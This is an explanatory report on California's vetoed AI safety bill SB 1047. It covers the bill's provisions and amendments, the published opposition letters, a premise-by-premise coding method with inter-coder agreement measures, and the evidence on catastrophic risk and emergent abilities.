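# The arguments published against California's AI safety bill SB 1047, premise by premise

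## What SB 1047 required and who wrote against it

SB 1047, short for Senate Bill 1047, was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons and large cyberattacks. Its formal title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The Legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His main stated reason was that it singled out models by size and cost.

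In the months between, investors, AI companies, professors, trade associations and members of Congress published letters and articles against the bill. Some asked the Legislature to change or drop it, and others asked the governor to veto it. The Legislature amended the bill ten times over the same period, so a description that matched the April text could be wrong about the August one.

### Which models and which harms

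A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone can download, run and fine-tune it. Most of the letters about SB 1047 call such models "open source". Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the copies.

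The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the final text, which both houses passed and sent to the governor. Its duties apply to developers of "covered models", meaning those whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, so the two thresholds coincide. At half that price, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. From 2027 a state agency could reset the compute threshold, but the dollar threshold would change only with inflation.

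Someone who fine-tunes a covered model becomes the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. Otherwise the original developer remains responsible, according to the blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. The bill calls the copies that remain the original developer's responsibility "covered model derivatives", which include unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The final wording does not quite match thezvi's reading, because the clause on fine-tuned derivatives covers copies whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Read literally, fine-tuning that costs $10 million or less produces neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. This looks like a drafting error, which no court had to resolve because the bill was vetoed.

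The harms at issue are "critical harms", which a covered model or a derivative must have caused or "materially enabled". There are four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
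- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill does not specify how many casualties count as "mass casualties". It excludes harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public elsewhere, and harms involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to them.

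### What a developer had to do

Developers had to do most of the work before training started. They had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers such as state hacking groups. They also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy and derivative under their control, but not copies on other people's machines. They had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Opponents called the shutdown requirement a kill switch, as did the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysis that April.

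The central document was a written safety and security protocol. The developer had to set out protections that would meet its duty to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed them. The protocol also had to describe how the developer would test the model and its derivatives, how the tests allowed for later modification, and what conditions would trigger a shutdown. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a copy. It could redact trade secrets, confidential information and details that would endanger the public, but the state Attorney General could ask for the full version.

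Before using a model for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation.

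From January 1, 2026, an independent auditor would check the developer's compliance each year, and the developer would publish a redacted audit report. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would sign an annual statement of compliance, the first within 30 days of the model's first use or release. The developer would also have 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about any "safety incident," such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

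The whistleblower provisions were broader than the rest of the bill. A developer could not stop employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid safety advisers. An employee could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, covered or not, even if the employer had broken no law. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

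The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could seek civil penalties for violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model whose compute cost $100 million. The Attorney General could also seek injunctions, damages and punitive damages. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

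The bill also required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. This applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the new compute thresholds, audit rules and guidance. The bill called for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would depend on funding from the Legislature.

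### Twelve versions in seven months

An earlier version of the bill, dated March 20, required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability". A hazardous capability was the ability to enable a catastrophe in a way that would be significantly harder without a covered model, including any ability that would appear only after experts had modified the model. Developers who could make the determination certified it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Developers who could not had to adopt the protocol, the shutdown capability and the other safeguards.

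In April the Legislature renamed this provision a "limited duty exemption", the term used in the mid-April print of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The June 5 print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows both deleted and added wording, so it preserves the text that the Senate passed in May as well as the changes that followed. Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the exemption, and from then on every covered model faced the same duties.

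LegiScan's *Bill Texts* page lists twelve versions of the bill. The votes in the table below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page, and the July and August wording comes from the official digests on CalMatters' *SB 1047* page. The fullest account of the August changes is Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which lists them one by one. Calvin is a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

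| Date (2024) | Stage | What the text contained or changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill | First text | FastDemocracy |
| March 20 | Senate amendment | Covers models above 10^26 operations or with similar expected performance. Positive safety determination, perjury clause, Frontier Model Division, uniform public price lists | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| April 8, 16 and 30 | Senate amendments | By April 16 the determination is a "limited duty exemption" | California Legislature |
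| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee amends; Senate passes the bill 32–1 on May 21 | Still 10^26 operations or equivalent performance, with no cost condition. Developers must still "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability | California Legislature |
| June 5 | Assembly amendment | Adds the $100 million condition and drops the performance test. "Reasonable assurance" replaces "reasonably exclude". Shutdown duty applies to copies that the original developer or a cluster operator holds. A copy whose fine-tuning used over 25 percent of the original compute is no longer a derivative | California Legislature |
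| June 20 | Assembly privacy committee's amendments | Ends the limited duty exemption. Puts the Frontier Model Division under a new five-member board. Requires outside audits from 2028. Sets the fine-tuning line at 3 × 10^25 operations | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| July 3 | Assembly Judiciary Committee's amendments | Lists unlawful acts and lets the Labor Commissioner sue as well as the Attorney General | CalMatters |
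| August 19 | Assembly Appropriations Committee's amendments, which Wiener's side announced on August 15 | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance". Ends the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause. Limits civil penalties to harm or imminent risk. Adds the $10 million fine-tuning floor. Brings audits forward to 2026 | Calvin and CalMatters |
| August 22 | Assembly floor amendment | Official digest the same in substance | CalMatters |
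| September 3 | Enrolled text, after votes of 48–16 in the Assembly (August 28) and 30–9 in the Senate (August 29) | Final wording | FastDemocracy |
| September 29 | Veto | | FastDemocracy |

Senator Scott Wiener's office reported the Assembly vote as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from the day of the vote. The European Audiovisual Observatory gives 48–16, which matches the legislative record.

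The June 5 and August 19 amendments changed the most. The bill had required "reasonable assurance", an unusual phrase that the June text explained only by saying it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The August text replaced it with reasonable care, the care a reasonable person would have taken in the situation, which Calvin describes as the most common standard in existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs). The August text also no longer named full shutdown and deletion of the model among the remedies a court could order, and it dropped the uniform price lists. Developers now had to record specific tests before release, whereas earlier versions required them to specify the tests before training.

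Some of the August changes tightened the bill. They moved audits from 2028 to 2026 and required redacted versions of safety protocols to be made public, where developers would previously have sent the protocols only to a state office. They also extended the ban on running a model that carried an unreasonable risk to any purpose beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, including a company's internal use of its own model. In July the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) had pointed out that the bill did not mention private use, which left companies with in-house models unsure how it applied to them.

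### Who wrote against it, and who for it

From here on, "opposition document" means any published letter, op-ed, statement or company submission that asks for the bill to be withdrawn, rejected, vetoed or changed. This includes documents from people who wanted a better bill as well as those who wanted none.

Investors were the loudest group. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an open letter in June, which Fortune (2024) covered along with the quarrel that followed. A second letter, from Andreessen Horowitz (2024) to Wiener, is dated August 2. The incubator Y Combinator organized a letter from startups. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that more than 130 startup founders signed it, while ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports over 140 companies.

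OpenAI, Meta and Google each wrote against the bill. OpenAI's opposition became public in August, and two former employees answered it with a letter to Newsom, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead proposed amendments, some of which went into the August text. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) also asked for changes in an August 8 letter to Wiener, saying they supported responsible AI development but wanted a bill that would not harm the open-source community. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that trains open models, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing them.

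The best-known academic opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, who published an op-ed against the bill. Academics at the University of California and Caltech issued collective statements. An *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill was still gathering signatures online in mid-September, after the Legislature had passed it.

The Chamber of Progress (a technology industry group) and a coalition of business associations were on record as opponents by the bill's first committee hearing in April. By June, the Assembly's list of opponents also included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another technology group. Think-tank analysts also published commentaries, which count as opposition documents if the analysts called for the bill to be changed or defeated.

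Some of the opposition in Congress came from Wiener's own party. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic representative from the San Francisco Bay Area, wrote to him on August 7. The House Science Committee Democrats posted her letter on their website, along with a letter to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly. Eight of California's 52 House members signed a joint letter that month.

The letters from a16z, Lofgren and Mozilla's group all date from the first eight days of August, so they are about the July 3 text, which included a Frontier Model Division, a perjury clause and a standard of reasonable assurance.

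The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, endorsed the bill, as did Elon Musk.

Wiener answered his critics in public and often by name. On May 20 he asked for suggestions in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024), pointing out that he had published an outline of the bill eight months earlier. On July 1 he wrote to the two investment firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). Despite that title, he still called both firms respected and talented organizations. He replied to Lofgren on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate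 Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), four days before his side announced the last large set of amendments.

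## How a letter is broken into premises and coded

Lofgren's three-page letter to Wiener makes claims about the science of testing AI, liability, open-source software and California's economy. Any of these could be true while the others are false, so a single verdict on the whole letter would be of little use. This report therefore breaks each letter into premises. A premise is one claim that a writer offers as a reason for a conclusion, worded so that it could be true or false on its own. Coding a premise means giving it labels from a fixed list, so that readers can compare claims from different letters.

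### From document to premises

The coder first decides which texts count as opposition documents. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* is an easy case because it reproduces a letter that ends "we urge you to veto SB 1047" above the names of eight organizations. A letter counts as one document, however many groups signed it. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) never mentions a veto, but she calls for "the opposite approach" and offers to help Wiener write AI legislation, which amounts to asking for a different bill. The coder excludes news reports, even accurate ones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California’s AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) appeared on the day OpenAI sent its letter, but the coder uses the letter instead.

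Next the coder splits the letter into premises. *Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) describes software that maps public debates about energy projects paragraph by paragraph, because sentences are often too short to carry a full meaning. Letters about SB 1047 need smaller units, since Lofgren makes two different claims about catastrophic risk in consecutive sentences of one paragraph. The coder separates two claims if one could be false while the other is true. A claim made three times in a letter counts as one premise.

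People rarely write out every step of an argument, so the coder also supplies the unstated link between the claims and the conclusion. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects from the Lex Fridman podcast, and 76 percent rested on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Speakers left 42.5 percent of their value judgments unstated, compared with about one in ten of their factual claims. The missing step in a policy letter is therefore likely to be a judgment about what a law ought to do.

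The coder writes the missing step in the weakest form that still gets the writer to the conclusion, and marks it as supplied. A stronger version would make almost any opponent easy to refute. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs what it calls the Distraction Argument. That argument claims that talk about existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. It then claims that anything with those effects distracts from the harms that AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues attribute this chain to no particular person, so they can make it as complete as they like. Someone who thinks SB 1047 has its priorities wrong need not believe in any of the four effects, and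 a coder who attributed them to her would be adding claims she didn't make.

Each premise then goes into one family, based on its subject rather than the conclusion it supports. The five families are risk and benefit (how large the danger is and whether the bill would reduce it); liability; open models; thresholds; and innovation and jurisdiction.

Risk stance is a separate code, because a writer can attack the liability clauses while agreeing that AI might cause a catastrophe. It has five values:

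- **Accepts:** the writer treats catastrophic harm from AI as a real possibility that deserves precautions.
- **Evidence lacking:** the writer holds that nobody has yet shown the danger to be real or significant.
- **Wrong priority:** the writer holds that other harms deserve attention first or more.
- **Denies:** the writer holds that AI will not cause such harm.
- **Silent:** the writer never addresses catastrophic risk.

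A document receives every code that applies to it, so the code counts can add up to more than the number of documents. "Silent" applies only when no other code does.

### The version check

Koçak and colleagues sort premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgments. A premise's type helps show what could settle it. Only later events can test a forecast that companies will leave California, and no document can settle a value judgment. A coder can check a claim about what the bill requires against the bill's text, but only by reading the right version.

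*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, identifies four misstatements by opponents, about how certain of safety a developer had to be, the meaning of perjury, the reach of the kill switch and which developers the bill covered. It also describes a real fault: under the May 16 text, someone could alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it. An opponent who made that complaint in May was right, but it was out of date after June 5, when the Assembly limited how much fine-tuning a derivative could undergo. Legislators also changed the bill partly to calm fears that rested on a misreading, so a coder who looked only at the final text could mistake a false claim about an early version for a true one about a fault the Legislature had fixed.

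Li's op-ed appeared on August 6, so the coder checks it against the July 3 text, as with Lofgren's letter. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) still showed that text as the latest on August 7. Li makes a small error when she writes that the bill regulates models that use a certain amount of computing power "or cost $100 million to train", because the text had required both since June 5. OpenAI wrote on August 21, two days after a large set of amendments, and correctly referred to the Board of Frontier Models rather than the Frontier Model Division, which those amendments had abolished.

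### Two paragraphs of Lofgren's letter

In the second paragraph of the letter that the House Science Committee Democrats posted, Lofgren argues that the bill demands things that scientists cannot yet deliver. In the third, she discusses the harms the bill is meant to prevent. The table lists six premises, three from each paragraph.

| Lofgren's words | Premise | Family | Risk stance | What would test it |
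|---|---|---|---|---|
| "still in its infancy" | Researchers lack the standards and evaluations that the bill would depend on | Risk and benefit | None | The state of AI testing in August 2024 |
| "which does not yet exist" | The bill makes firms follow guidance that nobody has written | Liability | None | Whether the July 3 text told firms to follow the guidance or only to consider it |
| "bases its liability provisions" | Firms could be liable under that unwritten guidance | Liability | None | The July 3 list of unlawful acts |
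| "heavily skewed" | The bill concentrates on catastrophes and largely ignores harms such as discrimination and deepfakes | Risk and benefit | Wrong priority | The July 3 definition of critical harm |
| "little scientific evidence" | Research gives little sign that advanced models lead to mass casualties or weapons | Risk and benefit | Evidence lacking | The paper she cites, and later research |
| "ample evidence" | Discrimination and misinformation are already a problem in people's communities | Risk and benefit | Wrong priority | Research on those harms |

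In her second paragraph, Lofgren writes that developers have no standard evaluations to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm. She concludes that premature requirements cast doubt on whether the bill would protect the public. The unstated premise is that a state should not impose safety duties before experts agree on how to test for safety. The paragraph contains no stance on risk, although a hurried coder might enter "evidence lacking". Her point about evaluations could be true whether the danger is small or large, and a supporter of the bill could use it to argue for more caution.

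A second coder might also put all three of these premises under risk and benefit, since Lofgren's conclusion is about whether the bill would work. But the content of a premise decides its family, so the two about guidance go under liability.

The third paragraph contains two arguments, though it reads as one. Lofgren holds that there is little evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, citing a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on open models. She also holds that the bill neglects harms people already suffer. The unstated link is that a safety bill should target harms in proportion to the evidence for them.

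The letter gets both codes because new facts could weaken or refute one argument without affecting the other. The premise about evidence would fail if investigators showed that a model had helped someone build a weapon, and the complaint about priorities would lose most of its force if California passed separate laws against deepfakes and discrimination. The letter does not get "denies", because Lofgren says there is "little" evidence, not none, and because she allows in the next paragraph that the risks of some open models might justify precautions, though she concludes that current evidence suggests otherwise. The codes do not record whether she was right on either point.

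### Li's harms and the word "hypothetical"

Li's op-ed is harder to code. She never mentions weapons, cyberattacks or mass casualties, so one coder could call it silent. Another could enter "accepts", because Li says the bill fails to solve "the very real issues it was authored to solve", and Wiener wrote it to prevent catastrophes. But she finds it "most alarming" that the bill does not address the potential harms of AI, "including bias and deepfakes". Those are the only harms she names, and the bill was never about them, so her remark about "very real issues" is weak evidence of what she thinks about catastrophes.

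The code here is "wrong priority", marked as doubtful. Li uses bias and deepfakes to test whether the bill addresses AI's harms, which ranks them above the harms that it does address. Swoboda and colleagues found a similar confusion among both critics and defenders of existential-risk arguments, with writers using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing. They propose reserving "existential" mainly for human extinction. Lofgren calls the bill's concerns "existential", although its critical harms start at $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

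"Hypothetical" is the hardest word to code in these documents. It can mean improbable, which comes close to denying the risk. It can mean unproven, which falls under the code "evidence lacking". Or it can mean only that something has not happened yet, and a writer who takes the risk seriously could use it that way. There has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, and many people who work to prevent one would agree that it is hypothetical in this last sense.

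Lofgren uses "hypothetical" in two senses within two paragraphs. She calls the guidance hypothetical because nobody has written it, but she contrasts hypothetical risks with "demonstrable" ones, so there the word means unproven. The rule is to look for the word the writer contrasts with "hypothetical". If there is none, the code is "evidence lacking", the middle reading, again marked as doubtful.

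### An opponent listed as a supporter

Even a writer's position for or against the bill can be recorded wrongly. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), dated October, ends with a table of leading voices on SB 1047 that lists OpenAI as "Pro". OpenAI (2024) had put the word OPPOSE in the subject line of its August 21 letter to Scott Wiener, the bill's author, and Bloomberg Law had reported the company's opposition that day. The only support for the entry is a shortened web link that doesn't identify the document. The table also calls Wiener "Anthony Wiener" and describes Nancy Pelosi, a member of the House, as a senator, so it was probably never checked line by line.

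The mistake is still understandable. OpenAI's letter opens with praise for Wiener's leadership and support for the intent behind some of the bill's provisions, and the company states its opposition only in the fourth paragraph. The paper's bibliography also includes a news article about AI employees who supported the bill, and someone may have mistaken the employees' position for their employer's.

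OpenAI's letter also shows why opposition to the bill and the reasons for it need separate codes. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener responded that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right, because although OpenAI mentions the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models, it objects that a state would run them, an objection that would apply to any state law on the subject. All of the letter's premises fall under innovation and jurisdiction. Its risk stance is "accepts", because it treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as matters for national security agencies.

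OpenAI also suggests that states write laws on bias in hiring and on deepfakes. This suggestion gets a different code from Li's similar list of neglected harms because OpenAI is dividing work between levels of government and does not rank deepfakes above weapons in its letter.

### How often two coders agree

Two people who apply these rules to the same letter will sometimes disagree. The share of passages on which they agree is a simple measure, but a misleading one when a code is rare, because two coders who hardly ever use a code will agree almost everywhere just by leaving it out. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

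alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative value means the coders disagree more than they would by chance.

Suppose two coders read 20 passages and decide whether to assign each one the code "denies". Both assign it to the same two passages, and each assigns it to one passage where the other does not. They agree on 18 of the 20 passages, or 90 percent, so the observed disagreement is 0.10. Together they have made 40 decisions, 6 yes and 34 no. The probability that two of those decisions drawn at random would differ is 2 × 6 × 34 ÷ (40 × 39), or about 0.26. Alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.62.

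If the code had applied to half the passages, the same 90 percent agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.8. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on codes that reach 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8, so 0.62 would fall below both thresholds. Settling one of the two disputed passages would raise alpha to 0.78 if the coders agreed to leave the code out, or 0.83 if they agreed to apply it, which is enough for at least tentative conclusions. With only a few dozen documents, a single sentence can determine whether a rare code looks reliable.

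Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two coders, has the same sensitivity. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of whether people can interrupt AI agents, reports kappas of 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for three coding decisions. Most of its incidents fell into one category, which makes kappa understate agreement, so the study recommends reading kappa together with the raw agreement rate.

Discussion between coders raises their agreement scores but doesn't necessarily improve the coding. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how 60 language models behave when a user pushes them, agreement among the human coders (alpha) rose from 0.46 to 0.79 after one person ruled on the disputed cases. The study attributes most of the gain to the consistency of that person's rulings rather than to agreement between people.

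One reader did all the coding in this reference, so agreement between coders (alpha) cannot be calculated. Each code is based on a short quotation, and readers can check the code against that passage in the letter and dispute it.

### Language models as coders

A language model could serve as a cheap second coder. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) says that at least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyze public comments on proposed rules. The closest test of the idea is *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), which gave four models 1,260 public comments on a federal rule about which foods stores must stock in order to accept food stamps. The models were Gemini-3.1-pro, GPT-5.4, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Medium. Each model recorded whether a comment supported or opposed the rule and what its main argument was. Najera and colleagues compared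 the results with their own classifications of 150 comments.

The models identified whether a comment expressed support or opposition with an average accuracy of 93 to 96 percent in the first round of tests. They were much worse at agreeing on what a comment was about. When each model could name the argument in its own words, all four agreed on only 1.4 percent of comments, and they gave three or four different themes for 78 percent.

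Najera and colleagues then gave the models 17 categories that nutrition experts had written for the same rule. All four models now agreed on 30 percent of the comments, but their accuracy in choosing the category ranged from 41 percent for Mistral-Medium to 70 percent for Gemini. The researchers conclude that the expert list hid the disagreement without resolving it. The premise families used for SB 1047 form a similar but shorter list, so two coders who agree on a family may still have read the sentence differently.

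Reasonable readers can label the same argument differently. In one of the comments, a convenience store worker wrote that stocking requirements would make perishable food spoil. GPT-5.4 labeled this a burden on small stores, Gemini labeled it inventory waste, and the other two models chose small business impact. None of these labels is wrong. Similarly, Lofgren's premises about missing guidance could go under liability or under risk and benefit.

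Najera and colleagues also had one person label 40 of the comments and then look at the models' labels. That person changed 21 of their own labels. Twelve of the new labels matched one a model had already proposed, and the other nine matched none of the models' first-round labels. For this annotator at least, seeing the models' labels prompted new thinking as well as agreement.

Narrower questions produce better agreement. Spangher and colleagues used models to extract 13.6 million claims from comments on federal rules, then to match the claims with particular provisions and with agencies' replies. Human annotators checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps and found 95 percent correct. In a blind check of 52 pairs of claims, the human and the model agreed 87 percent of the time on whether the two claims made the same point, with a kappa of 0.80. Koçak and colleagues report similar success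 with extraction. Two reviewers examined 200 chains of reasoning that models had drawn from the podcast transcripts and had no reservations about 196. That check tested whether the models invented anything, so it does not establish that a different reader would have supplied the same unstated premises.

When Spangher and colleagues asked language models to write comments on proposed rules, most of the models agreed most often with government commenters and least often with labor unions. Writing comments is a different task from coding them, but the result is a reason to check whether a model codes every group's arguments equally well. Chenene and colleagues' software scored 0.94 out of 1 at recognizing arguments against an energy project when it took them from a particular person's or group's statements, but only 0.63 at recognizing arguments in favor. (The score combines the share of the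 software's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found.) This imbalance suits a collection made up of opponents, but it would make a comparison with the bill's supporters unreliable.

A human reader is still needed when several models code the same letter. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a study of the instruction files that programmers write for AI agents, found that three Claude models agreed with one another at kappas of 0.67 to 0.80 but with human coders at only 0.46 to 0.52. If three models gave Li's op-ed the same risk stance, that would be much weaker confirmation than three people reaching the same answer separately.

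## Claims about catastrophic risk and whether the bill would reduce it

On August 21, 2024, OpenAI told Wiener that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI had national security implications and that federal agencies should handle them. Six days later, eight trade associations and policy groups told Newsom that the harms in the bill were "entirely theoretical". OpenAI and the groups both opposed SB 1047, but evidence that AI can help someone build a weapon would weaken only the groups' argument.

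### Opponents who did not dispute the danger

OpenAI accepted that the danger was real, and most of its letter is about who should regulate AI. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, made only one claim about whether the bill would make people safer. He argued that if states competed with the federal government for the few people who understand these risks, they would dilute the available expertise and weaken the country's defenses against critical harms. He did not estimate how many such specialists exist or how many California would have needed.

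In Andreessen Horowitz's fourteen-page letter of August 2, chief legal officer Jaikumar Ramaswamy does not deny that AI could contribute to a catastrophe. He calls the protection of Californians "a laudable goal" and lists weapons of mass destruction, bioweapons and large cyberattacks as serious harms that federal law already punishes, but he does not say whether AI makes them more likely. The letter is coded "silent", marked as doubtful, because he mentions the harms only as crimes.

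Ramaswamy claims that the bill's benefits to California are "essentially nil". He needs this claim for his constitutional argument, which weighs a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Even a slight reduction in the probability of a mass-casualty attack might be a large benefit, since the harm would be so great. The letter contains no estimate of that probability.

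### The paper behind "little scientific evidence"

In a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats posted, Lofgren claims there is "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. She supports this with one footnote, which cites *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by 25 researchers about open-weight models.

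Kapoor and colleagues ask how much danger such a model adds to what people can already do with closed models or a web search. They call this the marginal risk, and they set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Describe the attack and the likely attackers.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Show what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
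6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They then check seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing emails to biological weapons, against these steps and find six of them incomplete. They note that open models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but that the same information is on the internet. They also cite two studies from early 2024 in which access to a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information an attacker would need.

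"Little" fairly describes that evidence as of early 2024. But a lack of evidence about the size of a risk is different from evidence that the risk is small, and Kapoor and colleagues make this distinction. They write that an incomplete study is not necessarily a flawed one, and that the research they reviewed is "insufficient" to characterize the marginal risk. Their paper is also about open models, whereas SB 1047 covered closed ones too. A footnote sets aside scenarios in which AI takes over, although one of the bill's critical harms involves a model that acts with limited human oversight.

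Kapoor and colleagues do agree with Lofgren that research should come before further intervention. They want governments to fund research, and to consider intervening further if it shows that the marginal risk is significant. Lofgren also cites a July 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised the government to monitor open models for now rather than restrict them.

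### Whether new abilities arrive without warning

Lofgren signed a second letter on August 19 with Anna Eshoo, another Democratic representative from the Bay Area. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) describe AI safety as an unsolved technical problem and conclude that the bill lacks an evidentiary basis. In a footnote, they say that "rigorous statistical analysis" had "debunked" a report of "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. The analysis they cite is by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

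An emergent ability is one that small models lack and larger models gain in a jump that couldn't have been predicted from the small ones. Safety researchers worry that a dangerous ability might appear in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If p is the chance of getting one token right, the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). As p improves, the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. For a 50-token answer, that chance is about 0.5 percent when p is 90 percent, 8 percent when p is 95 percent, and 61 percent when p is 99 percent.

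Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, or weights. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models when only a perfect answer counted, but it improved smoothly with size when the researchers counted wrong digits in the same answers. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance.

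They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Apparent emergence occurred with at most 5 of its 39 scoring methods, and two all-or-nothing methods accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed cases. The sudden jumps in performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the researchers switched to a graded score. They also produced apparent emergent abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

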